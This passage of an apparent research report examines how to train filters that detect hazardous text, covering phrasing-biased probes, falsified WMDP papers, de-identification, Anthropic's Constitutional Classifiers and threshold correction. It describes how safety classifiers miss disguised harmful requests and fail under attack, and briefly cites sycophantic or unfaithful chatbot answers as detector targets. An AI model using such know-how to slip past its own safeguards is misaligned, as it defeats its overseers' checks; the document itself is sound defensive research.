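When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless copies, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a lot about how people phrase harmful requests. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

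Some of the drop may come from how GPT-4o made the replacements. It was told to use words that looked or sounded like the originals, and one of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The probes may have misclassified odd requests like that for reasons unrelated to form. The requests were also short, and a whole document gives a classifier more evidence. But the size of the drop, and the recovery after rephrasing, make it unlikely that the probes were mainly responding to harm.

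Wang and colleagues' results understate the problem for redacted training sets. They trained their probes on intact requests, with words like "bomb" still in them, and the probes relied on the phrasing anyway. Redacting the training documents removes those words and leaves the classifier little except the phrasing to learn from. A filter trained on redacted protocols will probably flag protocols in general.

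A filter that relies on form may also miss hazards that come in another form. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful questions and tested them on another, AdvBench, the probes caught at most 43% of the harmful requests and in one case 0.4%. Such a filter therefore won't necessarily err on the side of caution.

Asking a language model to judge the text may work better. When Wang and colleagues asked the models they had probed whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But the researchers tested only the original requests, not the benign copies, so the result doesn't show how much the models themselves depended on phrasing.

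### Training on pairs

The obvious remedy is to train on paired examples. For each document in the flagged class, the builder adds a copy with the same structure, length and layout but harmless content, and labels it harmless. The toffee recipe would be paired with the honey-and-milk version. The two differ only in their ingredients and temperature, so the classifier can only tell them apart by using those details.

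Wang and colleagues' original and altered requests already form pairs of this kind, though they used the altered ones for testing. Training on them too would probably have made phrasing much less useful to the probes. It is unclear how well this would work for long technical documents.

Redacted documents have a more basic problem. Pairing works because the flagged document keeps the content that makes it hazardous, and redaction removes that content. If the builder masks both the toffee recipe and its partner, the two lines become identical but have opposite labels, so the classifier can learn nothing from them.

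A builder can get some of the benefit by replacing a dangerous detail with another of the same general kind. For instance, the flagged document would still name a worrying class of substance, while its partner would name a household one. This teaches the filter about the class but not the distinctions within it, and the hazard may depend on those distinctions. An expert also has to check that the substitute isn't dangerous itself.

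Both documents in each pair also need the same redaction or rewriting. Otherwise, the classifier could separate them by a language model's style, as it could with the rewritten WMDP papers.

### Falsified versions of the WMDP papers

Falsifying a document keeps more of its subject matter than masking it. O'Brien and colleagues falsified the flagged WMDP biology papers, but used them to train a language model rather than a filter. They hoped a model that had learned wrong information about biological threats would be harder to teach the correct information later.

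The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of each paper. The weakly altered version had changes that only an expert was meant to notice. The strongly altered version changed the text radically and repeatedly added concepts from high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the annealing phase.

Adding the falsified papers worked no better than filtering alone. On multiple-choice questions, the papers seemed to slightly slow the models' learning of the unwanted material during later attacks. On other tests they often raised the filtered models' scores, which surprised the researchers because an earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had succeeded. The researchers also trained a smaller model on replies that went along with harmful requests but gave incompetent help, and this did little to protect it from attack.

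O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The falsified papers were still full of biology, which may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers from superficial clues in the questions. Claude had also altered each paper separately, so the errors probably did not form a consistent set of false beliefs, and one paper might have contradicted another.

If the first explanation is right, altered papers are somewhat more promising for training filters than for misinforming models. Papers that make a model more familiar with dangerous biology presumably still contain many of the words and associations that a filter needs. The weakly altered versions look more suitable, because the strongly altered ones would train a filter to flag school biology. This is a guess until someone trains a filter on such papers and tests it on authentic ones. The result also suggests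 that builders can't assume falsified papers are safe to leave in a language model's training data.

### Hospital records with invented identifiers

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for much longer. Before they share patient records for research, they use software to find names, dates and other identifying details. Training that software requires records with the identifiers marked, but privacy rules make those records hard to share. One solution is "resynthesis", which replaces the real identifiers with invented ones. Like redacting a hazard, this alters the details that the classifier is supposed to find.

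Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification*, tested this on records from more than 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They trained the same tool on real or resynthesised records and tested it on both. They reported the F-measure, whose usual form is F1:

| Trained on | Tested on | F-measure | Accuracy |
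|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.960 | 0.990 |
| Resynthesised | Resynthesised | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Real | Resynthesised | 0.862 | 0.989 |
| Resynthesised | Real | 0.728 | 0.942 |

A builder who had only resynthesised records would have measured a score of 0.980, the best in the table, but got only 0.728 in use. Yeniterzi and colleagues concluded that resynthesis makes the records too regular. The accuracy column shows little of this drop, presumably because the great majority of words in a medical record are not identifiers and are easy to get right.

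Later work suggests that the loss in performance depends heavily on how the replacements are chosen. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) describes an experiment that replaced each identifier in the training data with a random choice from the words most similar to it. Choosing from the 200 most similar words made no significant difference to F1, but F1 fell to around 95% with 500 words and around 90% with 1,000. This is a trade-off for hazard filters, because the replacements that train the classifier best are also the closest to the original details.

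Bao and colleagues ran 11 existing detectors on text before and after a commercial tool had replaced the identifiers with invented ones. Recall on the replaced items fell only from 75.9% to 74.7%. The company that makes the tool ran the study, and the tool selected which items to replace. Even so, the contrast with asterisks is large enough to favour invented values over masks. The study also supports the worry about regularity, because the detectors often found values produced by Faker, a free program, more easily than the originals. Faker also generated patients' ages at random, so they no longer fitted the rest of the record.

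The most encouraging recent comparison comes from Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*. They trained one model on 4,470 annotated notes from a Belgian hospital and another on entirely synthetic Dutch notes. The comparison addresses the same question about transfer as the 2010 experiment, but its synthetic notes weren't altered versions of real ones.

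| Test notes | Recall, trained on hospital notes | Recall, trained on synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Primary care | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Synthetic | 96.6% | 99.8% |

On the hospital notes, the synthetic-trained model missed about three and a half times as much identifying text as the hospital-trained model. It did better than the hospital-trained model on notes from a general practice, a setting that neither model had trained on, but it wrongly removed more of the other text there (1.22%, compared with 0.29%). Changing the format of names and dates lowered its recall by at most 4.6 points, compared with 19.2 points for the hospital-trained model. These results suggest that real data from a single source can also be a narrow training set.

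Transfer will probably be harder for hazard filters than in this case. Names and dates follow familiar patterns, and a program can invent thousands of realistic ones. A technical passage is often dangerous because of the relation between several details, each of which would be harmless in another document. That relation is much harder to replace convincingly without either destroying the signal the filter needs to learn or recreating the hazard.

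### Government records that are no longer secret

A sensitive document can become harmless with age, even if no one redacts or alters it. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) used declassified US diplomatic cables from the 1970s to train a classifier that predicts whether officials had originally classified a cable. They had the text of nearly a million cables, along with information such as the sender and subject. The classifier found 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives.

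That is a good result for authentic text, but the researchers could test the classifier only on cables the government had released. Officials had withheld the text of another 410,539 cables, leaving only the sender, date and other details. Of the withheld cables, 5.2% had been marked secret, compared with 5.3% of the released ones, and officials had withheld many cables to protect personal information, so the two groups may not differ much in subject. Still, the test could not include the cables withheld on security grounds, which are the most similar to the material a hazard filter would need to catch.

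The labels were also unreliable. Souza and colleagues found that hundreds of the supposed false alarms were cables wrongly recorded as unclassified. A classifier trained on old security markings learns officials' habits and clerical errors along with whatever made the documents sensitive.

A custodian can avoid some of these problems by training on the restricted text itself. According to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about whether to declassify cables from 1995 to 1997, and cut the volume people had to review by 80%. An account from the American Historical Association adds that staff trained the model on the reviews of the 1995 and 1996 cables and tested it against the human review of the 1997 cables. The test used authentic documents, but they came from the year immediately after the training data.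 The department kept people in the process partly to notice when topics drift over time.

National Academies figures show that the model at first made confident decisions on 61% of the cables. After retraining, a quality check of cables it had declassified found 99.5% agreement with human reviewers. But the model's first round of decisions had declassified 98% of the cables and exempted 2%. If that split is about right, a program that declassified everything would have agreed with the reviewers nearly as often. The share of truly sensitive cables that the model caught would be a more useful measure.

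Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, has trained a model on actual classified documents. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes a model that learned which terms distinguish classified from unclassified documents in one subject area. The researchers studied how such a model's suggestions affected expert reviewers reading excerpts about a weapon system. When a suggestion wrongly labeled a classified excerpt unclassified and highlighted terms to explain why, the reviewers' accuracy fell by 25% from its baseline, which the researchers withheld for security reasons.

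## Generating near-hazard examples with a language model

A builder who has no hazardous documents to redact can write down what the filter should catch and have a language model generate examples of it. Anthropic trained its conversation filters this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes most of the procedure but omits some details for security.

### From written rules to training examples

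The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary English. Their short example is about chemical weapons:

| Permitted | Restricted |
|---|---|
| Listing common medications | Acquiring restricted chemicals |
| Explaining the properties of household chemicals | Purifying restricted chemicals |
| Explaining high-school chemistry | Scaling up production of restricted chemicals |

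They turned the list into training data in five steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes questions for every category. Under "explaining high-school chemistry", it might ask why salt dissolves in water.
2. The same model writes answers, some harmful and some harmless.
3. Another language model reads the results, and the researchers discard any refusals it finds.
4. The researchers widen the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and combining such changes.
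5. They add pools of ordinary harmless questions and answers, which they collected from contractors and not from users' conversations.

Nobody has to label the results by hand, because each question's label comes from the topic the researchers requested. If they asked for a question about "purifying restricted chemicals", the question is labelled harmful. This saves a lot of specialist labour, but a label can be wrong because the model doesn't always write what they requested.

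Sharma and colleagues used the data to fine-tune two classifiers, one for users' questions and one that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. To cover a new threat, they can add a rule, generate examples for it and retrain.

Step 4 works because translating a question preserves its meaning, so the translation can keep the original's label. As the researchers added more kinds of alteration and more training data, the classifiers generally caught more harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. If the builder translates the harmless examples too, translation could also prevent mistakes like those of the WMDP-trained filter, which flagged harmless French sentences.

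Altering a question can change its meaning, and then its label may be wrong. To guard against this in their test set, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model answer both the original and the altered question, and dropped the altered one if the answers had too little in common. A builder could do the same with training data, but would have to generate more answers. Paraphrasing also adds no new subject matter, a limit it shares with the rewritten WMDP papers. If the model never wrote a question about some part of a restricted category, paraphrasing its other questions won't cover that part.

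### Why permitted categories matter as much as restricted ones

The full list of permitted subjects for the chemistry filter is much longer than the list of restricted ones. It has three groups:

- harmless chemistry, such as "discussing the chemistry of cooking and baking"
- harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as "creating counterfeit money"
- harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as "making a sandwich"

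Without the first group, a classifier could do well in training by flagging all chemistry, and without the second, by flagging anything that sounded criminal. The third includes some odd entries, such as "purification of natural gas", "scaling up production of agriculture" and "accessing a college laboratory". These share words with the restricted rules, and the researchers presumably added them so that a word like "purification" would not raise the score by itself.

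Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the permitted list, keeping the pool of ordinary benign text in both versions. Including the permitted examples improved the detection of harmful prompts by more than 40%.

Harmless training examples help a filter catch harmful text. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because they let the builder lower the blocking threshold. Suppose a builder is willing to block 1 in 100 harmless questions, and the classifier gives many questions about soap-making a score of 0.85. The threshold then has to be above 0.85, so a harmful question that scores 0.8 gets through. If the builder adds soap-making to the permitted list and retrains the classifier, those harmless scores fall. The threshold can then drop to, say, 0.6, and the filter catches the harmful question.

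Writing style may also have contributed. Without the permitted examples, most of the text from this generator was in the harmful class, so the classifier could have learned to associate the generator's style with harm. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but both are reasons to generate harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

Removing any one of the three groups made both classifiers worse, especially the one applied to answers. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding subjects that one version of a classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the permitted list and retraining. Anthropic used a similar process to repair its biology filter in August 2026.

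### The cost on real traffic

An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, too many for a usable product. The researchers then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and added more altered examples. The improved filter for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. With so few refusals, a different sample could easily have given 0.25 or 0.5. With the prototype's rules, which were not limited to chemistry, the improved method gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

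The average hides a much higher cost for chemists:

| Harmless text | Blocked by the chemistry filter |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
| Users' chemistry questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4 points more than without the filter |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26.05% |

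Sharma and colleagues think the classifier did not understand advanced chemistry well enough, and larger classifiers did make fewer of these mistakes. The permitted list may also be part of the cause. It covers mostly household, school and ordinary industrial chemistry and has no category for graduate-level synthesis, so advanced laboratory language would appear mainly in the restricted training examples. If that is the cause, adding a few categories would fix the problem with less compute than a larger classifier.

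### What the 2026 version changed

In the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the classifiers far more than the data. They replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save computation, a probe inside the guarded model screens everything first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. They generated the training data with the 2025 method, using rules for all CBRN weapons.

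They tried one change to the labels, replacing the probe's plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels with graded scores from a larger classifier, but this made little difference. The probe also stopped improving after about a quarter of the dataset. Larger classifiers may still benefit from more generated text.

The final system refused 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic starting 1 December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, with extra computation of about 1%, down from 23.7%.

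Most of the drop in refusals probably came from other changes between the 2025 and 2026 measurements, such as the rules, the thresholds and the underlying models, rather than from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design's 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. The rate of serious failures under deliberate attack also fell, from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the lower figure is based on a single failure.

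The new paper gives no separate refusal rate for chemists or biologists using the final system, but it reports that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers in the comparison did. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using training data that looks more like real traffic and generating examples near the boundary between permitted and restricted content. These suggestions imply that the current data still has too few ordinary conversations and difficult cases.

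### What goes wrong in generated text

Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic. If a model responds to a restricted question with "I can't help with that" and the response stays in the set as a harmful example, the classifier may learn to flag polite refusals. Sharma and colleagues found it crucial to remove these responses. A builder can look for them by searching the harmful class for stock phrases and by checking whether the finished filter gives high scores to a batch of refusals.

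A less visible problem is that the examples may be too easy to classify. A model asked to write something harmful tends to make the purpose obvious, and its harmless examples may be on topics far from any hazard, such as baking soda. A classifier can separate the two almost perfectly without learning where the boundary between them is. The warning signs are near-perfect results on held-out generated text, with hardly any mid-range scores, and then erratic scores on real pharmacology or toxicology text.

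Generating examples closer to the boundary makes the labels less reliable. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new ways to disguise harmful requests, but they did not train the chemistry filter on this second source of data because its supposedly benign examples were so close to the restricted categories that they added noise. An expert would have to check such examples, as with borderline papers.

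The generator can also get the science wrong. It might write a confident "harmful" answer that describes an impossible procedure, or a "harmless" one that includes a detail an expert would withhold. Only the second mistake clearly trains the classifier to let dangerous text through. The first may do little damage if the answer still has the vocabulary and structure of a real one. But if the generator keeps making the same error, the classifier may come to rely on a feature that real documents won't contain. Automatic checks are weak here because a model that lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge won't detect the mistake. When grading answers, Sharma and colleagues found that automatic scoring could fail to distinguish general knowledge from specific, usable instructions.

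As with the rewritten WMDP papers, the classifier may learn to recognise model-written prose. This matters more for a pretraining filter, which is applied mostly to text by people, than for a filter applied to a chatbot's answers, which are also model-written. Chen and colleagues suspected a related mismatch in their synthetic test. A simple check is to have the same generator write about gardening or tax law. If the filter scores these texts higher than human writing on the same subjects, it has learned to detect the generator's style.

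A language model that answers the same instruction 1,000 times will often reuse the same openings, order of points and handful of scenarios. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* that ordinary prompting tends to produce stereotyped and repetitive harmful text. To get more variety, they gave models invented identities, each with interests, habits and a way of provoking people, and had them comment on real Reddit threads.

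Four existing detectors missed most of these comments. On average, they caught 13.5% of the generated trolling, compared with 24% and 29% in two human-curated collections. They caught 31% of the comments generated from the categories of an abusive-language collection, compared with 63% in the collection itself. Human readers did much better, and the majority vote of five annotators was right for 96% of a sample of 100 harmful and harmless comments. The detectors may have missed the generated comments because they were subtle or because their style was unfamiliar, and the results can't show which. Lee and colleagues used the comments only for testing, so it is unclear whether they would make good training data.

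### Does more varied text train a better filter?

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training detectors on generated text. It covers four faults in chatbot answers: hallucination (inventing facts), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a supplied document) and toxicity.

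The researchers compared two ways of making a model produce faulty answers. They either asked for them in the prompt or used activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it writes. In the simplest form of steering, they record the signals for 128 examples with the fault and 128 without, and take the average difference, *v*. At each step of writing, they replace the signal *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where λ sets the strength of the steering.

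They then replaced all the faulty answers in an existing training set with generated ones, kept the original good answers, and trained a detector. They tested every detector on the original test set. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty answer higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Fault | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples |
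|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The original examples did best every time, by a large margin for sycophancy. Steering beat prompting for three of the four faults, but the last column overstates how well steering works because it shows the best of at least 28 attempts on each test set. Only 41 of the 136 steered runs did better than prompting.

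Stronger steering made the answers less coherent and generally more alike. The researchers measured similarity by compressing each set of answers, since similar texts compress more. In seven of the eight combinations of fault and generator, the sets became more compressible as the steering strength increased.

Detectors for sycophancy and unfaithfulness tended to do worse when the answers they were trained on showed the fault more strongly (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by a combined score for strength of the fault, coherence and variety. Without variety, the combined score had correlations of 0.38 and −0.05 with the detector's performance on those two faults. Adding the best of their variety measures raised these to 0.43 and 0.27. This is decent evidence that variety is worth measuring, but the correlations are too weak for a builder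 to rely on the score to pick the best training set.

A second project added generated text to human examples instead of replacing them. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, started with 600 examples in each of four categories, such as illegal activities and insulting language. They expanded the set in two stages:

- A fine-tuned model received a category name and a numerical summary of an existing example, and tried to reconstruct the text. The summary held too little information for an exact copy, so the result was a variation. This added 600 examples per category.
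- Another model rewrote the examples in new styles. Software rejected rewrites that were too similar to the original, no longer fitted the category or ignored the instructions, and sent them back with comments. This added 1,200 examples per category.

The researchers trained two small classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, and tested them on the test sets of BeaverTails and WildGuard, two public collections of harmful prompts. For comparison, they also trained versions on rewrites that had not gone through the checks. The scores are F1, averaged over the categories:

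| Classifier and test set | Original only | With reconstructions | With reconstructions and checked rewrites | With reconstructions and unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came from the reconstructions. Checked rewrites added 1 to 4 points. Unchecked rewrites helped in one of the four cases, made no difference in two, and lowered the score in the fourth. So a builder with a limited budget would probably do better to generate fewer examples and check them. The comparison doesn't show that generated text is as good as human text, because nobody trained a classifier on the same number of extra human examples.

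The checked rewrites were more varied than the originals. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct rose from 8% to 31% for BeaverTails and from 11% to 30% for WildGuard. Average sentence length also rose, from 14 to 26 words for BeaverTails and from 21 to 34 for WildGuard. Rad and colleagues rewrote examples in every category, so sentence length revealed little about which category an example belonged to. If only the harmful class contained generated text, a hazard filter could easily learn to rely on sentence length instead of content.

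The activation-steering results are the more relevant of the two for a builder who has no real hazardous text. Deshpande and colleagues replaced the original examples with generated ones partly because combining them hid differences in quality. When the two were combined, even poor generated text gave about the same result as the original data, since the result depended mostly on the real examples. A hazard filter trained entirely on stand-ins has no real examples to make up for poor generated ones. Neither project tested technical documents, though, and it is much easier to judge whether a generated insult is realistic than whether a laboratory protocol is.

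### Having a model label real web text

A language model can also label real documents instead of writing new ones. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and briefly explain each score. They report training a small classifier on 10,000 labelled examples and using it to help filter 600 billion tokens.

This approach avoids several problems with generated text. The pages have the spelling mistakes, menus and odd changes of subject that the filter will have to handle in use. The harmless class includes things nobody would think to put on a permitted list. Because both classes come from the web, the classifier can't tell them apart by whether a model wrote the text.

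Its main weakness is that a random sample contains few harmful pages. An appendix to the paper lists a larger training mixture, with 30,000 web documents and 9,000 toxic texts from other collections. The researchers also weighted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily when training the larger classifiers. They were looking for harm in general, including hate speech, which is common online. Weapons-relevant protocols are presumably far rarer, and 10,000 random pages might not contain one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used their keyword list to choose pages for labelling.

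The quality of the labels also depends on the model that writes them. Maini and colleagues tried several small models and found that the Llama models often gave harmless pages a 4 or 5. One of them gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses for suggesting self-harm and possible radiation exposure. The article had jokingly called the sun a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". GPT-4o-mini made fewer obvious mistakes, but it also labelled the test set, so the final classifier's score measures how well it agrees with GPT-4o-mini, not how often either is right.

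Maini and colleagues filtered the corpus with both the small classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, keeping the higher score. This caught more unsafe pages but also wrongly flagged more safe ones. The tradeoff was reasonable for them because they rewrote many of the flagged pages in a safer form instead of deleting them. A builder who deletes every flagged page would lose more from the same mistakes.

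It seems best to train a pretraining filter on both generated text and labelled web pages. A language model can generate examples of hazards that a web sample doesn't contain, though accurate examples may be dangerous themselves. Labelled web pages can supply most of the harmless class, especially pages that share vocabulary with the hazard. The harmless class still needs some generated text, in the same styles and languages as the harmful examples.

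## Setting the filter's threshold when the dangerous examples are stand-ins

A trained classifier gives every document a score, and the builder has to decide how high a score should lead to removal. A test set built from stand-ins is a poor guide to this decision because hazardous examples are far more common in it than in a real corpus, and because they aren't the documents the filter will have to catch. Only the first problem has a standard correction.

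### What a rare target does to precision

Precision depends on the share of documents that are hazardous (π), the filter's recall (R), and its false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of harmless documents it flags.

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The builder tests it on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, then runs it on a corpus of 400 million documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous. (These figures are invented, because nobody has published the true share.)

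| | Balanced test set | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Hazardous documents flagged | 950 | 380,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 50 | 19,980,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |

The filter has the same error rates in both columns. In the corpus, it removes about 5% of documents, about 98% of which are harmless.

If the 95% recall holds only for stand-ins, and recall on real hazardous text is 70%, the filter misses 120,000 hazardous documents instead of 20,000. The share of the corpus it removes barely changes, from 5.09% to 5.07%, so a builder who monitored only the removal rate would not notice the lower recall.

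The false-alarm rate, F, is much easier to check than recall. Almost every document in the corpus is harmless, so the share that the filter flags in a random sample is close to F, and the sample needs no labels. But F has to be very low even for moderate precision. In this example, 50% precision at the same recall requires F below 0.1%. A test on 1,000 harmless documents can't establish a rate that low. Even if the filter flagged none of them, F could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would give a precision of 24%.

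*DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for sheet music in a library's scanned pages that shows the same effect in practice. The first-stage filter processed 4 million pages and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.5%, but its precision was 1.5%. The filter was still useful because music pages were 40 times as common among the flagged pages as in the whole collection, and a second classifier would sort the flagged pages. Someone would have had to look through all 4 million pages to count the music pages it missed.

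### Correcting a score for the share of hazardous documents

If a classifier is calibrated for documents like its training set, about 95% of those scoring 0.95 belong to the flagged class. A score of 0.95 can then be read as roughly a 95% chance that such a document is hazardous. That reading is wrong in a corpus where the flagged class is much rarer.

The standard correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If *s* is the score, *t* the hazardous share of the training set and π the hazardous share of the corpus, then:

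corrected odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × π/(1 − π) ÷ *t*/(1 − *t*)

With a balanced training set, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19, and multiplying by 0.001/0.999 gives odds of 0.019, or a probability of about 1.9%. A document would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being hazardous.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a document is hazardous are the product of two things: how much more common such a text is among hazardous documents than among harmless ones, and how common hazardous documents are overall. The correction takes out the old overall share and puts in the new one, leaving the comparison between texts alone. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change "prior probability shift", and other authors call it label shift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) writes the assumption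 as a pair of conditions, where X is the text, Y its class, and the subscripts stand for training and use:

P(X_train | Y_train) = P(X_use | Y_use)
P(Y_train) ≠ P(Y_use)

Prior-shift adaptation requires that only the proportions of the classes change between training and use, while each class looks the same. This is reasonable for a diagnostic classifier during an outbreak, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), because the disease becomes more common but patients have much the same symptoms as before.

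Stand-in data breaks the first condition by design. The classifier has learned how common a text is among virology papers, or among a language model's imitations, and the builder needs to know how common it is among real hazardous documents. The corrected odds are therefore wrong by a factor that differs from one document to the next:

(how common such a text is among real hazardous documents) ÷ (how common it is among the stand-ins)

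A filter trained on a balanced set with journal papers as the flagged class might give a virology review a score of 0.95 and a forum post with practical instructions a score of 0.02. If 0.1% of the documents to be filtered are hazardous, correcting for that share gives the review a 1.9% chance of being hazardous and the post about 0.002%. But if texts like the review are 100 times rarer among real hazardous documents than among the stand-ins, and texts like the post are 100 times more common, the true chances are about 0.02% for the review and 0.2% for the post. The post is then about ten times as likely to be hazardous as the review, despite its much lower score.

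The correction cannot repair this, because it lowers every score by the same rule and so keeps the documents in the same order. Any threshold on the corrected scores removes the same documents as some threshold on the original scores. The correction also leaves any error in the logarithm of the odds the same size, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. If the stand-ins put the odds off by a factor of 100, the corrected odds are off by a factor of 100 too.

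There is also the question of what number to use for π. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate the new share from unlabelled documents, but they rest on the same assumption, so a filter trained on virology papers would produce an estimate of how much virology the corpus contains. Rarity makes things worse. The simplest estimate takes the share of documents flagged, *q*, and solves for π:

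π = (*q* − F) ÷ (R − F)

In the invented corpus, *q* is 5.09%, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. If the builder had measured the false-alarm rate as 4.9% instead of 5%, the estimate would double to 0.2%, and at 5.1% it would fall slightly below zero.

### The keyword list's precision and recall

The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built from WMDP papers is a good case for seeing how much such figures depend on the test set. They tested it first on held-out WMDP papers and rewrites, and then on the same documents plus web pages that Llama had labelled:

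| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewrites | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus labelled web pages | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The researchers concluded that the list was probably catching the vast majority of the documents they were after. The second row adds little support for this, because the list had already flagged every page they added. It could not miss any of those pages, so recall could only go up. Each harmless page among them counted as a false alarm, so the fall in precision shows how many harmless pages they added.

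Neither precision figure applies to the web, where Llama judged that about 11% of a sample of flagged pages contained the targeted knowledge. If that sample was typical, precision in the corpus was also about 11%.

The false-alarm rate also changed, but in the other direction. The published figures imply that the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the first test set, which were mostly about biology. On the web, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. So the harmless class also differed between training and use, and anyone who used the 53% in the precision formula would have greatly overestimated how much text the list would remove.

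### Thresholds that developers and researchers have used

Published thresholds range from 0.0105 to 0.939, but they can't be compared directly because a score depends on the classifier, its training mixture and how extreme its outputs tend to be. The share of text removed is a better basis for comparison.

| Work | Threshold | How the researchers chose it | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, main classifier | 0.0105 | To remove about 5% of the annealing data | 4.96% of annealing documents |
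| O'Brien and colleagues, weaker version | 0.5 | As a more lenient alternative | 0.94% of first-phase documents, 2.02% of annealing documents |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.939 | By comparing models trained at several thresholds | Not reported |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Highest F1 | On held-out educational web pages | 3% to 50% of tokens in a separate comparison |
| *DETER* | Set by the budget | By removing the highest-scoring documents first | 20% of tokens |

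Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 multiplied the share of annealing documents removed by only about 2.5. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much so that the filter would miss fewer dangerous documents. They also did little tuning, to avoid overfitting the filter to their own data.

The class-share correction shows roughly what the two thresholds mean. About 34% of the classifier's training documents were in the flagged class, compared with about 11% of the web pages that reached it through the keyword list. If the classifier was calibrated on its training set, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 19% chance that a web page contains the targeted knowledge, and a score of 0.0105 to about 0.25%. A builder who thinks that missing a hazardous document is *k* times as bad as losing a harmless one should remove everything with a probability above 1/(1 + *k*). A threshold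 of 0.5 therefore suits a builder whose *k* is about 4, and 0.0105 suits one whose *k* is about 400. A *k* of 400 doesn't seem excessive, because a single web page is worth little to a language model.

The list shortlisted 8.42% of web documents, and Llama's labels suggest that about 11% of these, or 0.93% of the first-phase data, contained the targeted knowledge. The 0.5 threshold removed almost the same share, 0.94%. The lower threshold removed much more than Llama would have flagged, which probably explains some of the odder removals, such as the story about oil prices. It is hard to tell what the extra removals achieved, because the researchers released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their main tests.

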